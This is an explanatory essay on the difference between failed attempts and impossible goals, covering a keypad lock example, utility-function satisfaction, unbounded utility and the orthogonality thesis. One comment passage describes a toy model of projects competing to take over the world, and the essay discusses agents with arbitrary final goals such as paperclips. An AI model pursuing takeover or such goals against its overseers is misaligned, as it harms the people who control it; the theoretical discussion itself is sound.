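# Goal Failure and Goal Impossibility: Is Every Utility Function Satisfiable at Some Level of Intelligence?

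## What separates a failed attempt from an impossible goal?

An attempt fails when one course of action does not reach its goal, whereas a goal is impossible when no agent could reach it by any course of action, even by luck. People easily confuse the two because the goal remains unreached in both cases. On one view, failure is common but impossibility is so rare that for every goal, some level of intelligence is enough to reach it. Whether this is right depends on what its terms mean, and the example of a lock with a four-digit code is enough to define them.

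### The basic terms

The lock's keypad accepts 10,000 codes, from 0000 to 9999. Suppose the owner drew one at random.

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, based on what it observes, to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Here it is a person or a robot at the keypad. The *environment* is everything outside the agent's choices that affects the outcome, including chance and other agents. Here it includes the lock's mechanism, its code, and the number of tries it allows. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the two as taking turns. The agent receives a perception from the environment, then takes an action. The agent is a function from the whole history so far to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. Such a function is a *policy*, a rule for what the agent does after every possible series of observations. "Start at 0000 and count upwards until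 the lock opens" is a policy, while entering 4831 is a single action.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A *goal* is a set of outcomes that count as success, often defined by setting a target level of utility. What "satisfied" means for a ranking without an obvious target needs separate treatment. In the lock example, an outcome scores 1 if the keypad opens the lock within the allowed tries and 0 otherwise, and the goal is to score 1. An agent that opens the door with a drill does not meet this goal.

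Time is part of the goal too. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a simple goal as a set of desired states together with a time horizon, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. It builds larger goals by combining simple ones in sequence or as alternatives, such as a maintenance robot's task of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. Opening a lock on the next entry and opening it eventually are therefore different goals with the same desired state, and an agent can be sure of achieving the second while having almost no chance of achieving the first.

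An agent's *level of intelligence* is how good it is at finding policies that score well, given its information, time and computing resources. *Universal Intelligence* gives a similar informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses the word in a similar way, to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out means to ends.

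### One lock, several kinds of failure

The distinction depends mainly on two properties of goals. A goal is *satisfiable* if some policy and the environment could together produce at least one outcome that meets it. It is *enforceable* if one policy achieves it whatever the environment does within stated limits. Enforceability is the stronger property and has its own theory. The table applies both properties to the lock.

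| Conditions | Best chance of opening it | Satisfiable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, no clue | 0.01% | Yes | No |
| Three tries, no clue | 0.03% | Yes | No |
| Three tries, four worn keys | 12.5% | Yes | No |
| 10,000 tries, no clue | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy lock without a code, any number of tries | 0% | No | No |

An agent with one try at the code fails 9,999 times in 10,000. Each failure is a *failed attempt*. The agent learns that the code it entered is wrong, but not whether the lock can open. The failure also doesn't show that the agent chose badly, because no other guess had a better chance. *Universal Intelligence* describes a milder case, a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. The best policy is always to guess one, and it loses half the time.

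With 10,000 tries, an agent can open the lock for certain by counting upwards, which takes almost no intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* makes the general point that trying a vast number of possible solutions may succeed in the very long run without much intelligence. But an agent can still fail. One that guesses at random and forgets what it has already entered will repeat itself, and it opens the lock within 10,000 tries only about 63% of the time. One that enters 0000 over and over does no better than with a single try. Such a failure is a *limit of one agent*, because a better policy was available with the same information and number of tries, and the agent did not use it.

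A lock that allows three tries falls between these extremes. If the keypad offers no clue, no amount of intelligence can make success certain, because an agent can enter only three of the 10,000 possible codes. This is a *limit of information or tries*, and more of either improves the odds. If four keys show wear and the code uses four different digits, only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders remain, and three tries cover an eighth of them. With 24 tries, an agent that notices the wear can enforce the goal, while one that doesn't has only a 0.24% chance. Schneier (2009), in *Information Leakage from Keypads*, applied this arithmetic to two real door locks and judged that one code was most likely 1986 or 1968 and the other almost certainly 1234. Knowing how people choose codes helps even when the keypad shows no wear. *Widely Reused and Shared, Infrequently Updated, and Sometimes Inherited* (2020),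 a study of how people pick and reuse PINs, cites earlier data in which ten of the most common four-digit PINs made up 15% of all those in use. Ten tries have roughly a 15% chance against codes of that kind, compared with 0.1% against a random code.

Whether a failure comes from the agent's own limits or from the limits of its information depends on what the agent could have observed. An agent that ignores visible wear on the keys and one that faces new keys enter the same three blind guesses and fail equally often, but only the first is at fault, because the second had nothing to notice.

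The dummy lock's keypad isn't connected to the bolt, so no series of entries can open it. More tries, better eyesight or greater intelligence would leave the chance of success at zero. Opening this lock by its keypad is an *impossible goal*.

Richens and colleagues use a measure that helps to keep these cases apart. They score an agent against the best available policy instead of against success itself. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if

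P(success with its policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success with the best policy).

Their theorems apply to an agent that sees the full state of its environment, but an agent can also be compared with the best policy when the code is hidden, as long as both have the same information. With three tries and no clue, an agent that enters three different codes has δ = 0, although it fails 99.97% of the time. An agent that enters the same code three times has a third of the best possible chance of success, so its δ is two thirds. At the dummy lock the best possible chance is zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and every agent has a perfect δ of 0. Because δ measures only the agent's own shortcomings, a low δ is no evidence that the goal is attainable.

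### Knowing that a way exists

It may sound odd to call the three-try lock satisfiable for someone who doesn't know the code. Moore (1980) raised the same worry about a combination safe in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action*. Any person of normal abilities is physically able to dial the combination that opens the safe, but Moore considered it highly misleading to conclude that someone who didn't know the combination could open it. The difficulty disappears if the person has the combination on a piece of paper, because reading the paper and then dialling is a policy they can carry out from the start.

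On Moore's account, the ignorant person does not know which action "dialling the combination" is. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) formalizes the same gap in logic with a guessing game. Player A secretly chooses 0 or 1. Player B then knows that a winning move exists, but not which move it is, because B cannot tell the two situations apart. Logicians call B's knowledge *de dicto* (that there is some winning move) as opposed to *de re* (of a particular move, that it wins), and the paper holds that an effective strategy requires *de re* knowledge.

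This is a good reason to deny that the ignorant agent has the *ability* to open the lock, but not to call the goal impossible. B may still pick the winning move, and one guess in 10,000 opens the lock.

### From one case to all cases

A goal is impossible if no policy could reach it, however the environment responded. A failed attempt shows only that one action did not reach the goal on one occasion, so no single failure implies that the goal is impossible.

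McCarthy and Hayes (1969) defined "can" in a way that respects this difference in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the founding papers on reasoning about action in AI. They treat the world as a system of connected machines. To find out what one machine can do, they replace the signals on its output lines with signals from outside the system. The machine can bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would eventually produce it, regardless of what the machine would actually have sent.

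Their illustration uses three linked counters, here called A, B and C, all starting at zero. If nobody interferes, A sends B a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, so B reads 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, never 1. A can make B read 1 by sending it a 1 at the first step instead. C cannot, because its signals only add to the 2 from A. The fact that B never reads 1 therefore doesn't show whether a given component could have made it do so.

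The answer depends on where the boundary lies between a person and their environment. If the boundary is at the joints, the person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve that. If it is at the nerve signals that reach the muscles, the person cannot jump over the building but can still ride a unicycle. If it is further back, at an imagined organ of will, the person cannot dial the President's private number because they do not know it. McCarthy and Hayes observe that one could go on narrowing until a person can do only what they actually do, which makes the word "can" superfluous. Every goal a person failed to achieve would then count as impossible.

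They also list senses in which a computer program "can" achieve something, and these apply to the lock. In the most generous sense, some sub-program exists that would do the job, whether or not the program knows of it. Any lock with a code can be opened in this sense. A stricter sense requires that the sub-program's success follow from information in the program's memory, by a proof the program can check. An agent without clues can't open the lock in this sense. In the strictest sense, the program's ordinary problem-solving procedure would actually find the sub-program. A dull agent doesn't meet this requirement even when the clues are sufficient.

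One way to show that no agent can reach a goal is to try every possibility. If all 10,000 codes fail, no single code opens the lock. But there are more policies than codes, and trying each code once would miss a mechanism that requires its code twice in a row. The other way is to find a reason that covers every case at once, such as the lack of a wire from the keypad to the bolt. *A Logical Study of Partial Entailment* (Zhou and Zhang, 2014) works with a logical counterpart of this. Given a set of background facts, it considers all the minimal sets of further facts that are consistent with the background and guarantee a statement P, and it interprets these as all the ways to achieve P. No such sets exist exactly when the background facts imply that P is false. In the same way, the missing wire rules out every candidate way of opening the lock, whereas a wrong guess rules out only one. The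 result also shows that impossibility depends on which facts are held fixed, and these change if the agent is allowed to rewire the keypad.

### The claim, stated exactly

The claim under examination is that for every utility function there is some level of intelligence at which some agent satisfies it. Write U for a utility function, ℓ for a level and A for an agent, with ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". Then the claim is:

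∀U ∃ℓ ∃A (A has level ℓ and A satisfies U).

Every agent has some level of intelligence, so in this form the claim means that for each utility function, some possible agent satisfies it. This standard is lenient, since an agent that does nothing but enter 4831 is enough to show that the goal of opening a lock with the code 4831 is satisfiable.

A much stronger claim results from moving one quantifier to the front:

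∃ℓ ∀U ∃A (A has level ℓ and A satisfies U).

Now a single level of intelligence has to be enough for all utility functions. Suppose there is an endless row of doors, each with a puzzle whose answer is the door's code. The puzzle and code change at every visit, so fixed habits are useless, and each door's puzzles are harder than the last door's. An agent satisfies a door's utility function by opening that door on every visit. Even if some agent is skilled enough for each door, one level of skill may not be enough for all of them, because there is no hardest door.

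*World Models in Pieces* (2026) expresses doubt about a claim related to the stronger one, that a single agent could keep its failure rate, as Richens and colleagues define it, below one bound for all goals up to a given complexity. A few badly handled transitions between states can dominate such a bound, and the paper calls universal agents of this kind "unattainable" and looks instead for guarantees on particular parts of the environment. This judgement applies to realistic agents, since an ideal policy would have a failure rate of zero by definition. Even an agent that met the bound would only be close to the best policy for each goal, and at the dummy lock the best policy achieves nothing.

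The claim also differs from the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The two have a similar logical form. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, words the thesis as "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", and *General purpose intelligence* requires only that for any goal system there exist a theoretically implementable algorithm of extremely high intelligence. But these statements are about having a goal, not achieving it. A brilliant agent could want only to open the dummy lock by its keypad and still never succeed.

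Arbital supports its thesis partly by counting possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a single one with a given property is enough to show that some mind has it. This argument works when minds differ in the relevant respect, as they do in what they want, but not for the dummy lock, where every mind fails for the same reason.

One utility function that no agent satisfies is enough to refute the claim: ∃U ∀A (A does not satisfy U). The function that scores 1 for opening the dummy lock by its keypad, and 0 for everything else, is an example. A defender may reply that the example is contrived because any sensible agent would fetch a drill, but drilling scores 0 under this function, so the universal claim is still refuted. The example does not refute the weaker view that impossible goals are rare.

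## When does a utility function count as satisfied?

A utility function ranks outcomes but doesn't define which ones count as success. The target was obvious in the lock example because that function takes only two values, but most functions take many. Suppose a cook is deciding whether to add one more egg, which may be rotten, to an omelette, and assigns a utility of 10 to a large omelette, 6 to a small one and 0 to a ruined one. These numbers don't determine whether a small omelette is a success.

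Utility numbers alone don't determine whether a utility function is satisfied, because their scale is partly arbitrary. Standard decision theory ranks gambles by their *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. On this theory, two functions represent the same preferences if multiplying one by a positive constant and adding a constant gives the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares such functions to Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling the cook's utilities and subtracting 15 gives 5, −3 and −15, which represent the same preferences. Under the rule "anything above zero is a success", the small omelette counts as a success on the first scale and a failure on the second. A target that names an outcome, such as "at least as good as a small omelette", gives the same result on every such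 scale, but someone still has to choose the target.

### Three readings

"Satisfied" could mean at least three things. On the *target reading*, an agent satisfies a utility function by reaching a level of utility fixed in advance. On the *best-available reading*, it does so by following a policy that no other policy beats in expected utility. On the *top-value reading*, it must bring about an outcome with the highest value the function assigns to any outcome, even if no policy could produce it.

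Whether the dummy lock's utility function is satisfied depends on the reading. No agent reaches a target of 1, which is also the function's maximum, but every agent does as well as possible. If that is enough to satisfy the function, the dummy lock is no longer a counterexample to the claim that every utility function is satisfiable at some level of intelligence.

When the options are finite, the best-available reading makes the universal claim true, for a reason unrelated to intelligence. With three tries at the working lock, an agent that learns only that its last code was wrong has 10,000³, or a trillion, possible plans, each with some chance of success. Because the number of plans is finite, at least one has the highest chance. Choosing among plans at random can't improve on it, because the resulting chance is an average of the plans' chances. Some possible agent follows the best plan,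 since an agent could be able to do only that. The same argument works for any utility function, as long as the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step and stops after a fixed number of steps.

### A button with no best moment

With infinitely many options, there may be no best one. Suppose an agent can wait as long as it likes before pressing a button. Pressing at step n gives a utility of 1 − 1/n, and never pressing gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use this example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* to warn that some utility functions have no optimal policy.

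Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. In general, an agent reaches a target τ below 1 by waiting until

n ≥ 1/(1 − τ),

so a target of 0.999 takes 1,000 steps. Any agent that can count far enough can be sure of reaching its target, provided the target is below 1. No agent reaches 1 itself, because 1/n is never zero.

There is no best policy either. If the agent presses at step n, waiting one more step would add 1/(n(n + 1)) to its utility, which is always positive, though only 1/10,100 at step 100. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, since delaying the whole random schedule by one step would raise its average utility. An agent that never presses gets 0, the worst possible result, which it could otherwise get only by pressing at the first step.

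An agent can arrive at this worst result by always preferring the better option. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows this with an earlier version of the example. An agent that lives for m steps does best to press at the last one, so the best moment to press moves later as m grows. In the limit of an infinite life, an agent following this policy waits forever and earns nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked. Hutter remarks, "Immortal agents are lazy." An agent that plans only a step or two ahead also waits forever, because at each step it plans to wait now and press at the next one.

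A standard theorem guarantees a maximum if the set of options is *compact* and the utility function is *continuous*. Compactness means that every infinite sequence of options contains a subsequence that approaches some option in the set. Continuity means that when options approach a limit, their utilities approach the utility of that limit. The theorem holds because some sequence of options has utilities that approach the lowest value that no option's utility exceeds. By compactness, a subsequence of these options approaches an option in the set, and by continuity that option's utility equals this value. Wyeth and Hutter use this kind of argument to show that AIXI, an idealized learning agent, has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function. The argument proves only that a best policy exists, and there may be no program that could find it.

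In the button example, the set of options is compact. Two histories count as close if they agree for a long time from the start. "Press at step 1,000" agrees with "never press" for 999 steps, so ever-later presses converge to never pressing, which is also one of the agent's options. But the utility function is not continuous, because the utilities of these presses climb towards 1 while never pressing has utility 0. If it were continuous, a long enough beginning of a history would determine its final utility to any desired precision. Here, after a million steps of waiting, the agent could still end up with 0 or with more than 0.999999.

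If never pressing gave a reward of 1, the function would be continuous and waiting forever would be the best policy. Discounting would also give the example a best policy. If each step of delay takes 5% off the reward, the best time to press is step 5, and if it takes off 0.1%, the best time is step 32. But discounting changes the agent's preferences, and the resulting impatience can make it do much worse on other tasks. Hutter notes that an agent with the 5% rate will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and that for every such horizon some task requires a longer one.

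### Options that always have a better one

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a similar puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock posed in 1983. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when to drink it, since waiting another day is always better but a bottle that nobody opens is wasted. A mortal drinker who knows when they will die can open it on their last evening, like Hutter's agent with a fixed lifetime, but an immortal drinker has no best day to open it.

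*An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, by Barrett and Arntzenius, describes an agent that takes the greatest possible profit on each of an infinite series of transactions and ends up worse off than one that takes the least. Suppose that at each transaction an agent may either accept one new numbered banknote and keep it, or accept three and hand back the lowest-numbered note it holds. The second option gains it one more note each time. But an agent that always chooses it hands back note 1 at the first transaction, note 2 at the second, and so on. If each transaction takes half as long as the one before, all of them finish within a finite time, and the agent has handed back every note it received. An agent that always took the single note has infinitely many. On the best-available reading, we must therefore compare whole policies, because an agent can make the best choice at every transaction and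 still follow the worst policy.

These puzzles matter for the universal claim even though nobody ever makes infinitely many choices, because "every utility function" includes functions over endless histories. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay in favour of bounded utility, quotes a passage which grants that the puzzles needn't trouble anyone in practice, but adds that it would be surprising if rationality depended on the number of choices being finite.

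### Utility without an upper limit

The button's utilities stay below 1, but EverBetter Wine might gain one unit of utility every day. A drinker who waited long enough could then reach any target utility, though there would still be no best day to drink the wine. An unbounded utility function causes a further problem when the agent is uncertain about its environment, because the expected utility it uses to rank policies may not exist.

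In some coin games, the average payoff, or expected utility, is infinite or undefined. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if this happens on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds 1 to the average, and the total is infinite. In the Pasadena game, the prizes alternate between gains and losses, and their contributions to the average are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Adding these in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected utility. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every case and is plainly better, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it has no expected utility either, so comparing expected utilities cannot show that it is better.

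Peter de Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that the same problem affects a very general kind of agent. The agent exchanges actions and perceptions with an unknown environment, and its utility depends only on its infinite sequence of perceptions. It gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, and some program can calculate lower bounds for these probabilities. De Blanc also assumes that the utility function is "computably unbounded", meaning that for any number, some program can find a beginning of a perception sequence that guarantees more utility than that. Every unbounded function that a program can approximate to any accuracy meets this condition.

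Under these assumptions, if utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof depends on utilities growing faster than probabilities shrink. If all programs are numbered, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. Every computable function falls below B(n) for infinitely many n. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then supplies perceptions with utility of at least B(n). A program can compute a lower bound on the probability of each such environment, so B(n) exceeds the reciprocal of that bound for infinitely many n. For those n, utility times probability is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

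More evidence doesn't help the agent, because every history is consistent with some environments of this kind. Changing policy doesn't help either, because these environments don't depend on the agent's actions and add the same enormous terms whatever it does.

This result undermines the best-available reading, since expected utilities can't single out a best policy if none of them is finite. A target for outcomes, such as "utility of at least 1,000", is still a definite goal, and one policy can be more likely than another to reach it.

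De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid his theorem's conclusion. One is to let utility depend on the world rather than on perceptions. He calls the assumption that utility depends on perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, and likens it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the people themselves. Without this assumption his theorem doesn't apply, though he thinks the argument might extend to other functions. Another option is to use a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if the utility of a perception sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility.

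A third option is to consider fewer environments. *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, an online post about an earlier version of the theorem, effectively does this. With the utility function U(n) = n, its expected utility never exceeds 3. But the post uses its own choice of possible worlds, and a reply pointed out that this choice violates de Blanc's conditions. De Blanc considers the simplest remedy to be a bounded utility function, whose expected utility is always finite.

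Paul Christiano's essay *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) puts the case against unbounded preferences without using programs, or even numerical utilities. Start from an outcome X₀ and suppose that there are ever better outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄ and so on. Each is so much better than the one before that an even chance of getting it or X₀ beats having the one before for certain. Now consider this lottery:

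½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

It is the same lottery as

½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₄) + …

Each bracket in the second line is better than the matching outcome in the first. If improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, then the lottery is better than itself.

Christiano thinks giving up unbounded preferences is by far the easiest way out, but concedes that people may not be able to, since mathematical convenience doesn't determine what they prefer. A commenter on the essay replies that unbounded utility is harmless as long as extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough. Zachary Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) also defends unbounded utility, arguing that it is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

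Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two gambles case by case and averaging the differences. This correctly ranks Altadena above Pasadena, because Altadena is always worth one unit more. It also cancels the environments in de Blanc's proof, which give every policy the same utility. But de Blanc's assumptions also allow environments that give enormous utility only to agents that start with one particular action. If two policies start with different actions, the differences in their utility again don't add up to a finite number, so Colyvan's rule doesn't solve the general problem.

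A bounded utility function avoids undefined averages, but it can still lack a best policy. The button's utilities all lie between 0 and 1.

### Functions that any behaviour satisfies

The opposite extreme is a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so the agent's choices make no difference. If that value is 5, every policy is a best policy and every outcome has the top value. On the target reading, satisfaction still depends on the target, because every agent reaches a target of 5 and none reaches a target of 6.

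*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) gives a less obvious construction. For any agent, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one this agent would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 in every environment by behaving as it does. An agent at the lock that enters 0000 over and over therefore maximizes its own function perfectly, while an agent that finds the code by counting upwards scores 0 on that function as soon as it enters 0001.

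The construction finds a function to suit a given agent, so it doesn't prove the universal claim, which requires an agent for any given function. It does show that maximizing *some* utility function means little. Grace (2021) takes this point from the AI researcher Rohin Shah and illustrates it with a creature that just twitches on the ground, which also maximizes a function that rewards whatever it does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees with Shah that, technically, maximizing some function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, but argues that Shah overlooks an important connection between the two.

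The practical remedy is to choose the function and any target before seeing the behaviour, because either can be fitted to the result afterwards. In the discussion of *If it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility*, an online post about whether people maximize anything, a commenter asks whether all behaviour maximizes some function. The reply is that it does, which is why one has to specify the function beforehand.

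### Fixing the target in advance

The table applies the three readings to the examples so far. For the wine, utility grows by one unit a day.

| Utility function | Which targets can an agent reach? | Is there a best policy? | Can an agent reach the top value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, three tries, no clue | 1, with luck | Yes, any three different codes | Yes, with luck |
| Dummy lock | None above 0 | Yes, every policy | No |
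| Button | All below 1 | No | There is none |
| EverBetter Wine | All | No | There is none |
| Constant 5 | All up to 5 | Yes, every policy | Yes, always |
| Dewey's function | 1 | Yes, the agent's own | Yes |

On the best-available reading, everyone succeeds with the dummy lock, while the wine drinker fails even though they can have any quality they name. Both results are wrong, and greater intelligence changes neither.

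The top-value reading depends too much on what one can imagine. If the cook adds a fourth outcome, an omelette that makes whoever eats it immortal, and assigns it a value of 1,000, no cook can satisfy the function any longer. Yet the kitchen, the eggs and the order of the other three outcomes have not changed.

On the target reading, the claim is about what agents can bring about, and it can be true of one target and false of another for the same function. The target must be a value that the function gives to some describable outcome. Otherwise, a target of 2 at the lock would trivially refute the claim. The universal claim is then that for every utility function, and every value it gives to some describable outcome, some possible agent can achieve at least that value. The dummy lock still refutes this claim. But for an ordinary function such as the cook's, whether some agent can reach a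 given target depends on the eggs, the kitchen and the cook's skill, not just on the form of the function.

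## Why think some agent could reach almost any goal?

The dummy lock shows that some goals are impossible, but one contrived example can't show how common they are. Three authors each support part of the case that they are rare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, holds that goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists seven things that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must assert. The physicist David Deutsch holds that the right knowledge is enough to achieve any physical change that the laws of nature allow. None of them argues that every utility function is satisfiable.

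The argument is as follows. A goal is satisfiable if at least one policy reaches it, even by luck, and the number of policies is vast. For almost any goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that pursues it. That agent could acquire whatever knowledge the goal requires, so only a law of nature could stop it. Few goals conflict with a law of nature, so almost every goal could be reached by some agent.

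### One success is enough

One policy that can reach a goal is enough to show that the goal is satisfiable (∃). Calling the goal impossible is a claim about every policy (∀), so one exception refutes it. Arbital's count of possible minds and the online essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* rely on the same asymmetry. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* adds that most minds may still share some property.

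For policies, this argument would be overwhelming if each one were an independent gamble. Suppose an agent makes 30 yes-or-no choices, which allows about a billion policies, and each policy has one chance in a million of reaching the goal. The chance that all of them fail would be

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(2³⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁷⁴,

or about one in 10⁴⁶⁶. But policies can all fail for the same reason, as they do at the dummy lock. If there is a 10% chance that a keypad has no wire to the bolt, there is at least a 10% chance that every policy fails, and another billion policies would not lower it.

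A commenter on Arbital's entry about the orthogonality thesis compares the argument to claiming that some integer has two distinct prime factorizations "because there are so many integers", when in fact none of the infinitely many integers does. The entry itself concedes that an appeal to numbers would equally support the existence of minds that think 2 + 2 = 5, so for a sceptic it establishes only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

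The argument depends on whether the possible policies together cover the outcomes in question. One of the ten thousand four-digit codes must open a four-digit lock, because together they cover everything the lock could require. Similarly, if a question has a correct answer short enough to write down, some policy consists of writing exactly that answer, and an agent can follow it without understanding the question. The argument succeeds for goals of this kind, and intelligence matters only for finding the right policy.

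The same asymmetry affects what people learn from history. Deutsch (2012) recalls in *Constructor Theory* that people once disputed whether aeroplanes and nuclear power were possible. A single flight proved that aeroplanes were possible, but no number of crashes could have proved them impossible. People therefore collect examples of goals they wrongly thought impossible, but a goal they wrongly think possible just remains unachieved, and nobody counts it as an error. This makes impossibility look rarer than it is.

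### Agents as tractable as their goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) bases the orthogonality thesis on the idea that an agent can use intelligence to pursue any goal. An artificial agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating digits of pi forever. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

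In his version of the argument, in Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky imagines aliens credibly offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in making a great many. They would estimate how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and search for a policy that produces a lot. How many paperclips a policy would produce is a question of fact, and people can answer it without valuing paperclips for their own sake, so an agent that did value them that way could answer it equally well. It would also see, as people would, that scientific research leads to more paperclips later.

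The weak form of his thesis is that because making paperclips is tractable, some possible agent has it as a final goal and is good at it. ("Tractable" here means solvable with a feasible amount of computing.) According to the strong form, this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient. For an agent with utility function U,

difficulty of pursuing U as a final goal = difficulty of finding policies that score highly on U.

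Yudkowsky is careful not to make the thesis true by definition. The right-hand side covers only the search for actions that affect the outside world, so if agents with odd goals had extra trouble keeping those goals, or building successors that share them, this would be evidence against the thesis.

The equation doesn't determine how large the difficulty is, and for some goals it is enormous. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent wants the SHA-512 value of a digital description of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a function that turns any data into a 512-bit number that looks random. If the values really were random, each state would have one chance in 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, of giving zero. People couldn't work out how to earn the aliens' money for this, and an agent that wanted it for its own sake would do no better. The goal of getting a single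 zero may still be satisfiable, by incredible luck. Yudkowsky's other example, making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, is impossible because it is a contradiction.

One commenter objects that the argument from tractability is about how hard goals are to accomplish, while the thesis is about how hard they are to hold. Yudkowsky argues only from achieving a goal to holding it. He says that if people could work out how to achieve a goal for pay, some agent could have it as a final goal and achieve it too. The case for satisfiability needs the converse, that if an agent can pursue a goal, some agent can achieve it, and the dummy lock is a counterexample.

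In the comments, Paul Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis. He suspects that some goals may make an agent less efficient. For example, agents that only want to spread their own influence might have an advantage, because other agents must keep suppressing internal processes that promote themselves at the expense of the overall goal. He thinks such a loss would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. In his toy model, two projects compete to take over the world, and each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. Losses of this size matter even less to whether a goal is satisfiable, since an agent that is 5% slower can often reach the same goal later.

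### Seven claims a denier must make

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

For agents with unlimited resources, Armstrong considers the thesis true. Any measurable goal can supply a reward signal, and AIXI maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI could never run on a real computer, so he imagines giving an agent like it the task of designing one that could exist in our world and pursue the same goal. If the super-agent would succeed, then the agent it designs is possible, even though the designer is not. A person who denies the thesis must therefore hold that there is some goal G for which all of the following are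 true:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being that had goal G, along with unlimited intelligence, time and resources, would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society with huge resources would fail to design one in a million years.
4. A highly motivated human society with plentiful resources could not achieve G itself.
5. No alien society could do so either.
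6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, would produce a highly efficient intelligence that follows G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure would produce one.

Armstrong calls these claims extraordinarily strong and derives the last six from the first. He thinks that denying that a society could achieve G goes against everything we know about human nature.

Two of the seven claims are plainly true if G is the goal of opening the dummy lock by its keypad, because no human or alien society could achieve that. Human nature is evidence about what people can be made to attempt. Armstrong imagines a powerful being that offers a society great goods for designing an algorithm with goal G and threatens to destroy the society if it fails. Such a threat could make people attempt almost anything, but they still couldn't open the lock by its keypad, because the keypad isn't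 connected to the bolt.

Whether the first claim also holds for the dummy lock depends on what it means to be efficient and have goal G. No such algorithm can exist if it has to be good at achieving G, but many could if it only has to aim at G and be good at achieving things in general. Armstrong's footnotes support both interpretations. In one, he adopts an informal test, by which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. In another, he writes that even logically impossible goals can exist, such as disproving *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". But no agent could produce that disproof from any starting position, so by the informal test no agent could have that goal.

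If that test were the definition of a goal, the claim that agents can reach their goals would be trivially true, because nothing would count as an agent's goal unless the agent reached it. An agent can have an impossible goal only if we can identify its goals in some other way, such as from the plans it makes and the options it rejects.

### Forbidden by nature or achievable with knowledge

Deutsch's argument is about whether goals can be achieved, which the orthogonality thesis does not address. The newsletter in/congruent's *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023) quotes the best-known version, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that every conceivable transformation of physical objects, including any conditions on time and resources, is either forbidden by the laws of nature, like faster-than-light communication, or achievable given the right knowledge. For example, genes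 contain the knowledge needed to turn air and water into trees, and brains contain the knowledge needed to turn raw materials into a radio telescope.

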